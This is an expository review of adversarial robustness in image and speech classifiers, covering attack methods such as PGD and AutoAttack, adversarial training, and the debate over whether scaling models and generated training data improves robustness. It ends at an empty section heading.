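# Does adversarial robustness improve with model size and generative purification, and do the gains carry across input types?

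## What adversarial perturbations are and how robustness is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input, within a stated limit, that an attacker chooses to make the model give a wrong output. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep giving the right answer under such changes. Image classifiers are the best-studied case. A classifier that labels ordinary photographs almost perfectly can mislabel the same photographs after changes too small for a person to notice. Speech recognisers and language models have similar weaknesses. Proposed defences include training larger models against attacks on more data, and purification, which passes each input through a generative model to remove the perturbation before the main model processes it. Judging these defences depends on measuring robustness well, which is difficult, and many published robustness figures have later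 proved far too high.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known image example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted every pixel value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007 on the input scale of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. That is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet then labelled the picture a gibbon (*Adversarial Examples*, a 2017 survey).

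Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network, in a similar way. For each of 100 recordings, they picked ten wrong phrases at random and, for each phrase, searched for a quiet sound to add that would make DeepSpeech output that phrase, letter for letter. Every attempt worked, an attack success rate (the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its aim) of 100%. On average the added sound was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, roughly the difference between background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. They had full knowledge of the network and fed it the audio files directly, with no loudspeaker or microphone in between. They described the change as nearly inaudible, but Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, said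 people could easily hear the targeted speech attacks of the time. Their own version hid the perturbation under louder sounds in the recording.

### Threat models and budgets

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat it as part of the defence, because nobody can test whether a defence works without one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, also sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

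Attacks differ in the attacker's goal and knowledge. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a specific one. A white-box attacker has the model's full design and weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and look at the outputs. Most robustness research assumes the white-box case because a defence that works only while its design stays secret will fail once the design leaks, a principle borrowed from cryptography.

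The remaining part, what the attacker may change, usually takes the form of a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$: the largest change allowed. Measuring the size of a change $\delta$ requires a norm, and two are standard for images:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the old image and the new one. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted the budgets that most later work uses. On CIFAR-10, which has small colour images in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck", the budget is 8/255 of the brightness range in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more classes, the L-infinity budget is 4/255.

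The two norms allow quite different attacks, so a model that resists one kind may not resist the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Changing every number by the full L-infinity budget of 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, far over the L2 budget. An attack that instead changes a single number by half the brightness range fits the L2 budget exactly, but that change is about sixteen times the L-infinity budget.

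Real attackers have no reason to respect either limit. Carlini and colleagues call such threat models highly limited, but defend them because a model that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly also fail against a less restricted attacker. A model that withstands every change within the budget may still fail against that attacker.

### Why small changes add up

A linear classifier makes the mechanism easy to see. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by a weight, adds up the products and picks one of two classes by the sign of the total. Let every weight be $+0.01$ or $-0.01$. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 who wants a lower score reduces every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. All 3,072 changes now push the same way, and the score moves by

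$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

If the signs are random instead, changes of the same size mostly cancel. The shift averages zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is $\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times 8/255 \approx 0.017$. An image with a score of 0.5 therefore changes class under the worst-case perturbation, but random noise would change its class only with a fluctuation of almost 29 standard deviations. (These calculations ignore that a value already at the end of the brightness range cannot move further.) Under the L2 budget of 0.5, the worst-case shift for this classifier is about 0.28.

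Goodfellow and colleagues showed that with $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, the worst-case shift is $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random shift grows only with the square root of that number.

They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly, but this claim has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is more non-linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The linear example explains why coordinated changes have a much larger effect than noise, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable.

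### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and projected gradient descent

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, in the strict sense, is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute the strict figure for a network of useful size, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly.

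That count is an upper bound, because an image may survive only because the attack missed a harmful perturbation. A better attack can break some of the survivors but cannot restore an image that an earlier attack broke, so for a fixed model, test set and budget, measured robust accuracy can fall but not rise as attacks improve. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. It is the share of inputs for which a proof, usually with a stated confidence, shows that no perturbation within a given size changes a correct answer. Croce and colleagues left it out of their benchmark because it is often far below the true value.

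The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It relies on the loss, a number that is large when the model's answer is bad. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for every pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss. The attacker moves every value a small step in that direction, pulls back any value that has left the budget, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the reference method. In L-infinity one step is

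$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

where $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights, $L$ the loss, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the operation that pulls the image back inside the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues had used a single step of this kind, with $\alpha = \epsilon$, which they named the fast gradient sign method.

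PGD can get stuck on one of the loss's many peaks. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had very similar heights. They concluded that no attack using gradients alone was likely to do much better.

That was too optimistic about how people would use PGD in practice. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures to a fixed step size and to the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. When a model is extremely confident, that probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction in which to change the input. One CIFAR-10 model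 had 79.67% robust accuracy under an improved PGD with cross-entropy, but only 41.16% when Croce and Hein switched to a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's scores.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to address these failures. It is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls, one using cross-entropy and the other using the scale-free loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes without using gradients and keeps those that lower the model's score for the correct class. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

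AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy below the reported figure for all but one of 49 published models. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the exception, the measured and reported figures differed by 0.03 points, and the model's developers had used an attack that required far more computation.

RobustBench is the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built around this test. It lists each model's clean and robust accuracy, its architecture and whether its training used extra data. The maintainers rerun the evaluation themselves, and if another attack yields lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, they report that too. They accept only models that have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules tend to make standard attacks fail without removing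 the harmful perturbations. The same-output rule excludes purification methods that add random noise to each input.

AutoAttack is still widely used. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, calls it a popular benchmark and relies on it. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the perturbation budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors identify the resulting images almost perfectly. This objection is fair for an attacker who runs AutoAttack unmodified. It is weaker for one who knows that a detector is in place, because AutoAttack's perturbations are designed only to fool the classifier, not to evade detection.

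### Adaptive attacks

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and optimises the perturbation against it. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without one to be of very limited use, because existing attacks were tuned on existing defences and may fail against a new defence for reasons unrelated to its robustness. The most common reason is gradient masking, where the defence makes the gradients unusable but the harmful perturbations still exist. An attacker can often get round this by replacing the component that causes it with a smooth approximation, or by averaging gradients over several runs if the defence is random.

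By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some adaptive evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen of these defences from leading conferences and broke them all, mostly with simpler attacks than the defenders had tried. The defenders had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them.

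This limits what a fixed test like AutoAttack can establish, and Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test. For example, one CIFAR-10 model uses k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and makes the gradients nearly useless. Its developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack cut this to 18.5%, and Croce and colleagues then cut it to 7.4% just by restarting Square Attack 30 times. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% under AutoAttack, and the results of the best attacks on it now differ by hundredths of a percentage point. Neither model's robust accuracy is proven, but the second model's has held up against many more attempts to lower it.

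### Adversarial training and its cost

Mądry and colleagues trained that model on inputs attacked afresh at each training step, a method called adversarial training. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

The average is over $k$ training images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and $\delta_i$ is the perturbation of image $i$, which must stay within the budget $\epsilon$. The inner maximisation is the attack, in practice a few steps of PGD. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The attack has to be rerun after each weight update because an old perturbation may no longer be the worst one for the new weights.

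The method takes much more compute than ordinary training because of its inner loop. Ordinary training makes one forward pass per image to get the loss and one backward pass to get the gradients. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that every attack step adds another pass in each direction. Ten attack steps, a common choice, therefore bring the total to eleven of each. An attack step needs no gradients for the weights, so its backward pass can take less compute, and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the overall compute at nine times that of a regular training step.

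### Diffusion models and scaling laws

A diffusion model is a generative model that turns noise into data step by step. Developers build one by mixing random noise into real images, at strengths ranging from very slight to enough to erase the image, and training a network to estimate the noise in each mixture. To generate a new image, they start from pure noise, have the network estimate the noise, subtract a little of it, and repeat, often for dozens of steps, until the picture is clean. Robustness researchers use these models to produce extra training images and for purification, where the process starts from a partly noised copy of the input.

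A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, its training data or the compute spent on it. Compute is usually counted in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations. Researchers train many models of different sizes, record the loss of each and fit a curve. A common form, which Bartoldson and colleagues adapt to adversarial training, is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

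where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training examples, and the other letters are constants that the fit supplies ($\alpha$ here has nothing to do with the step size in PGD). The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. The exponents set how fast: if $\alpha$ were 0.3, halving the first term would take about ten times as many parameters. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. Debenedetti and colleagues fit a simpler curve, with accuracy proportional to a power of the FLOPs, which has no such floor or ceiling built in. The choice of formula matters most far outside the range of the training runs, where two curves that fit the same points equally well can give very different predictions.

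## The view that larger models and more data bring robustness

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues classifies 44% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack. Researchers who expect scale to raise that figure think the network was too small, and its 50,000 training images too few, for a task much harder than ordinary classification. Theorems support both claims. Experimental support came later, once generated images had eased the shortage of data and a few groups had enough compute to adversarially train models with hundreds of millions of parameters.

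### Why robustness takes more capacity and more data

An ordinary classifier only has to put its training images on the right side of a boundary, while a robust one must also keep the boundary at least the full perturbation budget away from every image. That can force the boundary into a much more complicated shape, which Mądry and colleagues argued a small network cannot represent. They tested this on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, by training networks of increasing size against attacks. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, describe the outcome as a sharp transition. The smallest networks had a robust accuracy of roughly 10%, no better than guessing. Accuracy jumped to roughly 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million.

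Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) made the matching argument about data in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. In *Does Order Matter*, More, Das and colleagues (2026) summarise this and other results as showing that robust learning can require far more labelled examples than standard learning, even when the data follow a very simple model.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) gives an extreme case. For a training set of 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's, the construction uses inputs with 23 features. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, and a fixed but arbitrary rule assigns one of two labels to each of the 4.2 million combinations. The last feature is a copy of the label, scaled down to a tiny size $\delta$. An ordinary learner can classify every input correctly from the sign of the last feature. But an attacker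 with a budget of $\delta$ can set that feature to zero, so a robust classifier has to know the rule. Such a classifier exists, because the attacker's budget is too small to flip any of the large features. However, 50,000 examples reveal the rule for at most 1.2% of the combinations, and any learner has to guess on the rest. Averaged over all possible rules, its robust accuracy is at most 50.6%.

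This is a worst case, because the labels of real photographs don't follow arbitrary rules, but Prach and Lampert found a milder version in real data. They projected CIFAR-10 images onto directions that contain only a tiny part of the variation between images, and an ordinary network could still classify what was left. A robust classifier can't use those directions, because a small perturbation overwrites them. Larger training sets reliably gave higher robust accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (images like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes).

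Prach and Lampert also found that networks built to be robust could fit their training images robustly but still did poorly on new ones. They name the amount of data as the main factor because capacity was not the bottleneck for those networks. Their tests used a small L2 budget of 36/255 and counted only provable robustness, so the finding may not transfer exactly to networks trained against PGD.

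### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke connect model size and data in a single theorem. It concerns smoothness, which they measure by the Lipschitz constant: the smallest number $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ for which

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \mathrm{Lip}(f)\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

holds for all pairs of inputs. If the constant is small, a small perturbation can only change the output a little. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $d$ the number of values in each input and $p$ the number of parameters. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise level, meaning the part of the variation in the labels that the inputs do not determine. The theorem says that, with high probability, every function $f$ in the model class satisfies

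$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i)-y_i\right)^2 \le \sigma^2-\gamma \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge \tilde{\Omega}\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the margin by which the training error falls below the noise level, and $\tilde{\Omega}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. With as many parameters as examples, $p = n$, the Lipschitz constant has to be of order $\sqrt{d}$, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image with its 3,072 values. Reducing it to order 1 takes $p = nd$, which for CIFAR-10 is about 150 million parameters. Merely fitting the labels takes about 50,000.

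The proof first bounds the probability that one fixed function fits random labels. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions under which a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Such a function is therefore unlikely to give +1 on half the data and −1 on the other half. The chance that it fits all $n$ labels is at most about $\exp(-nd/L^2)$, where $L$ is its Lipschitz constant. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions. For one of them to fit by luck, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, and solving for $L$ gives the law.

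Distillation, which trains a small network to copy a large one, is not a practical way to avoid the law, because the small network's bound improves only by a factor logarithmic in the large network's size. Early stopping can avoid the law, which applies only to models that fit their data more closely than the noise level.

The theorem proves that size is necessary for a smooth fit, but not that it is sufficient for robustness. Bubeck and Sellke show that about $nd$ parameters are enough to write down a smooth function that fits every label. Their example has a bump of the right height at each training point and is zero elsewhere. It would be useless on new images, since most of them would fall where the function is zero. The theorem also doesn't establish which function gradient descent finds.

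In 2021, it was an open problem how a smooth fit on the training data relates to robust accuracy on new data. More and colleagues have since solved part of it. They prove that if a sufficiently smooth function fits its training labels more closely than the noise level, its loss under attack must be higher on new data than on the training data. A large, smooth model can therefore be less robust in use than it appears in training.

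*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the assumption about the data distribution. For arbitrary bounded data, it proves a weaker bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, under which extra parameters still allow a smoother fit. It also proves a bound of order $n^{1/d}$ that does not depend on $p$, so if the number of examples grows faster than exponentially with the dimension, no model of any size can fit them smoothly. This is no obstacle in practice for images, because with 50 million examples and 3,072 dimensions, $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.006.

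Bubeck and Sellke also applied the law to real datasets, though they stressed that this was highly speculative. They replaced $d$ with a smaller effective dimension, because real images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. For MNIST they estimated this dimension at 15 to 150, which puts the predicted parameter count, $nd$, between one and ten million. The networks of Mądry and colleagues became robust somewhere between 200,000 and three million parameters, so the prediction was rather high but far closer than the classical rule of one parameter per example. For ImageNet they predicted 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the largest robustly trained networks at the time had at most about one billion. They suggested that good robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because nobody had trained a large enough network.

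That estimate could easily be ten or a hundred times too high. It assumes an effective dimension in the thousands, but Bubeck and Sellke also cite a published estimate of about 40, and with that value $nd$ drops below one billion. They also used the full ImageNet collection of 14 million images, whereas the standard benchmark's training set has about 1.3 million.

### Generated training images

Researchers with enough money could train larger models, but they had no more CIFAR-10 images to train them on. On a small dataset, adversarial training soon leads to robust overfitting, in which the loss on attacked training images keeps falling while robust accuracy on test images gets worse.

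In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained generative models on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then added new images sampled from these models to the adversarial training set. With 100 million generated images, a small network, PreActResNet-18, reached a robust accuracy of 58.5%. A larger network had reached 59.5% in 2019 using additional real photographs.

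This works even though the generator was trained only on data that the classifier could have been trained on directly. A likely explanation is that the generator learns how images vary within a class, and the classifier can learn this variation from the generated samples. A classifier that gets a fresh image at every step also cannot memorise particular ones.

If that is right, better generators should make better classifiers. The usual measure of a generator's quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). Researchers pass real and generated images through a standard image-recognition network and record the features it computes. They then compare the means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

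$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscripts stand for real and generated. A lower FID is better, and zero means the two sets have the same means and covariances.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested this view in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, using images from a newer diffusion model. Robustness rose as FID fell. With 50 million generated images, their network of 267 million parameters reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, which set the CIFAR-10 record.

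*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal representations, in addition to its generated images, to train the classifier. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, this raised both clean and robust accuracy over training with generated images alone, and adding more images still helped.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

By 2023 it was clear that larger networks, more images and better images all improved robustness, but dividing a fixed budget among them was still guesswork. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for a formula for the best split. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, a standard convolutional network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters. The training data came from seven generator settings, with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. Each run used between 5 million and 100 million images ($D$). With rare exceptions,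 the network saw each image only once, so a larger $D$ meant more new data.

To the general form $A/N^{\alpha}+B/D^{\beta}+E$ they added the quality of the images, by letting $B$ and $E$ depend on FID. With their fitted constants filled in, the law is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

where $L$ is a test loss that combines performance on clean and attacked images. The exponents are small, so improvement is slow. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. The last term, which no increase in size or data can lower, is 0.67 at an FID of 6.79 and 0.56 at 1.65, the figure for the best generator in the study. Better images therefore achieve something that no amount of poor images can. The negative exponent in the middle term looks wrong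 at first, since it makes that term smaller for worse images. It means that there is less to gain from adding more of them.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula's main constants on 40 runs with the best generator and its two FID exponents on three other generators. The fit was good, but it left out small networks trained on very large datasets, which did worse than the formula predicts. The formula also predicted the losses for two generators that it had not been fitted to, but it failed for the worst generator, which required a more complicated formula.

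A budget limits $N$ and $D$ together. For language models the usual rule is $\mathrm{FLOPs} \approx 6ND$. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token (a word or piece of a word) in the forward pass, and the backward pass takes about twice as much again. For adversarial training Bartoldson and colleagues found

$$\mathrm{FLOPs} \approx 7822\,ND$$

with an error of at most 1% in more than 9,000 measurements. The ninefold cost of an adversarial training step explains part of the difference. In units of one forward pass, such a step takes 27 against three for an ordinary one: 20 for the ten attack steps, one for the output on the clean image and six for the weight update. The update takes twice the usual amount because the loss they used, TRADES, compares the outputs on the clean and the attacked image and so has to process both.

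Nine times six is only 54, which leaves a factor of about 145. The most likely source is the type of network. In the language-model rule $D$ counts tokens, and each weight acts once per token. Here $D$ counts whole images, and a convolutional network applies the same weight at many positions in each image. A WideResNet for CIFAR-10 has three stages, which work on grids of 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 positions and hold weights in a ratio of roughly 1 : 4 : 16. On average a weight therefore acts

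$$\frac{1\times 1024+4\times 256+16\times 64}{21}\approx 146$$

times per image, which is almost exactly the missing factor. So most of the difference between 6 and 7822 comes from what $D$ counts, and only the ninefold part is a price paid for robustness.

Minimising the loss for a fixed value of $ND$ gives the best division of the budget:

$$N^{*} \propto \mathrm{FLOPs}^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D^{*} \propto \mathrm{FLOPs}^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

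Since $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, the exponents are 0.48 for size and 0.52 for data. Ten times the compute should therefore go into a network about three times as large, trained on slightly more than three times as many images. Language models follow a similar rule. Extra data helps less when the images are poor, so the balance shifts toward size. A separate fit for the generator with an FID of 35.54 gave exponents of 0.73 for size and 0.27 for data.

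By this standard, the 2023 record model was too large for the compute used to train it and had trained on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network of 79 million parameters with the same compute. It reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, 0.9 points more than the 267-million-parameter record model, and needs less than a third of the compute to classify an image. They then used more compute to train a network of 366 million parameters on 500 million images (300 million of them distinct), which reached 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Both runs used one real image for every seven generated ones. A third network trained only on generated images and still reached 71.7%.

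The law also predicts that a network half the optimal size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training compute, if it trains on about 2.2 times as many images. That is worthwhile for a model that will classify many images after training, because a smaller network uses less compute on each one.

Optimists are drawn to these results mainly because a formula fitted to smaller runs correctly predicted how to improve on the record. However, the evidence comes from one family of networks on one dataset of tiny images, and the same formula implies that robustness cannot exceed roughly 90% on any budget.

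### Adversarial training on ImageNet

ImageNet is a better test of whether these results apply to ordinary photographs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) made an early attempt at adversarial training on ImageNet, using single-step perturbations. Their models became robust only to single-step attacks. Some did better on attacked images than on clean ones, because the attack computes its perturbation from the correct label and the models had learned to recognise the label from the perturbation.

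Later work used multi-step attacks and better architectures. Singh, Croce and Hein developed a training recipe that worked across several modern designs (*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*). By 2023 the best models had about 200 million parameters and reached just under 60% robust accuracy at the usual budget of 4/255.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, then increased model and dataset size together with a method called AdvXL. Their largest model has one billion parameters, and their largest dataset, DataComp-1B, has about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. Web images come without class labels, so they used the text half of CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space. They trained an image network to give each attacked image a vector close to that of its caption.

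Two shortcuts made this feasible. Most of the training used shrunken images and an attack of only one or two steps, and a short final phase used full-size images and three steps. In a trial on a small model, shrinking the images to half their width and height cut compute by 75% and lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the final phase, the same model reached only 39.3%.

The table gives their results for base (B), large (L) and huge (H) vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. "Images seen" counts repeats and leaves out the short final phase. Robust accuracy is measured against a 20-step PGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

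| Model | Training data | Images seen | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1K (1.3 million images) | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | plus ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | plus ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
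| ViT-H | plus ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | plus LAION-400M (400 million) | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | plus DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

On ImageNet-1K, going from ViT-L to ViT-H added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy. With ImageNet-21K and longer training, the same step added 2.2 points. The larger network helped little until it had more data, which agrees with the near-even split that Bartoldson and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. New images also helped by themselves, as ViT-L gained 1.4 points from ImageNet-21K without seeing more images in total. The last row is harder to interpret because size, data and training length all changed together, and it took nearly 80 times the compute of the first.

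The billion-parameter model, ViT-g, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.9% on clean images, compared with 59.6% and 78.9% for the best earlier model, but took about 12 times as much compute to train. Its robustness also extended to L2 attacks, although Wang and colleagues had trained it only against L-infinity attacks. With an L2 budget of 2, it reached 70.4%, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier L-infinity model. Wang and colleagues saw no sign of saturation. ViT-g thus became fairly robust on ImageNet with a tenth of the parameters at the lower end of Bubeck and Sellke's estimate, though that estimate did not include a threshold for good accuracy.

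Some of the same researchers later trained a complete CLIP model, ΔCLIP, against attacks from the start, again on DataComp-1B (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025, *Double Visual Defense*). It classifies ImageNet photographs zero-shot, by matching each one to written class names without training on ImageNet's labels. Its robust accuracy was 60.0% at a budget of 4/255. The best earlier robust CLIP, which was OpenAI's finished model with a short round of adversarial training on ImageNet, reached 42.5%. ΔCLIP is also a larger network and was adversarially trained on far more images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of adversarial training from the start.

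Its clean accuracy on ImageNet is 74.8%, close to the 76.6% of OpenAI's CLIP. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs, it scores 46.1%, compared with CLIP's 77.5%. Robustness at this scale still lowers accuracy on hard images.

OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images without adversarial training, had zero robust accuracy in the same test. Scale alone does help against cruder disturbances. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, under image corruptions and attacks that do not use the model's gradients. Ten times as much data lowered the attack success rate by about 3.2% on average, and a network ten times as large lowered it by about 13.4%. The number of training images did not reliably predict how robust an individual model was. On a standard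 set of corruptions such as noise and blur, a model trained on 142 million images had the lowest error rate, 9.6%, while those trained on two billion or more had rates between 15.4% and 37.5%.

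## The view that scale alone will not close the gap

The best CIFAR-10 models classify nearly all clean images correctly but still fail on more than a quarter of them under AutoAttack. Sceptics accept that scale has narrowed this gap but doubt that further scaling can close it with a realistic amount of compute. Some of their best evidence comes from researchers who set the robustness records.

### Small returns from extra compute

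Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, which took more than ten thousand GPU hours. They varied the size of the network (36 to 266 million parameters), the number of attack steps in training (one to ten), the loss, the activation function and the length of training. Some runs used a million generated images and others used none. They then divided the range of training compute into 19 bins, kept the model with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each bin, and fitted a curve to these winners:

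$$\text{accuracy} = C \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}, \qquad C = 50.86$$

The constant $C$ depends on the unit of compute and cancels out when comparing two budgets. Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01} \approx 1.023$, so a model at 70% would rise to about 71.6%. A hundred times the compute would raise it to 73.3%. Electricity use grows almost in proportion to compute (the fitted exponent is 0.95), so the first 1.6 points take about nine times the electricity.

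The fit is fairly loose. R² is 0.76, so compute accounts for about three quarters of the variation among the winners, and the runs span only two orders of magnitude of compute. The exponent is rounded to 0.01, so the fitted value could be anywhere between 0.005 and 0.015, and ten times the compute could add between 0.8 and 2.5 points. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that they have no confidence intervals and tested only one dataset of small images.

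Debenedetti and colleagues also failed to reproduce a result from Gowal and colleagues, who had reported 63.58% for a large WideResNet trained with a million generated images. Debenedetti's team followed the same recipe and checked their code against the published code, but got 59.92%. According to their own power law, closing that gap with compute alone would take almost 400 times as much, which is more than the whole range they studied. They took this as a sign that the best recipes depend on fragile details. Such implementation details could also easily hide or mimic the effect of compute in their fit.

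Optimists reply that the curve mostly measures what happens when compute grows and data does not. The 59.92% model trained for 400 epochs. If an epoch is the usual 50,000 images, it saw 20 million images, and its training took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs by the compute formula of Bartoldson and colleagues. Their own best model used about 34 times as much compute. The power law predicts an increase to 62%, but the model reached 73.71%. It trained on 300 million distinct generated images, made by a better generator, and Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the power law doesn't account for data quality. The 2023 record model supports this explanation, because it reached 70.69% with 50 million generated images and essentially the same architecture as the 59.92% model.

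The AdvXL models for ImageNet also improved much faster than the power law would suggest. From the smallest model to the largest, compute grew nearly 80-fold while robustness rose from 52.5% to 68.2%, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.06. Here, too, data grew along with compute.

Debenedetti and colleagues largely agree with the optimists about data. In their runs, generated images improved robustness far more efficiently than compute alone, and network size mattered more once those images were available. Their result is best read as a claim about compute without new data, and the optimists have little evidence against that claim.

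### The extrapolated ceiling and its cost

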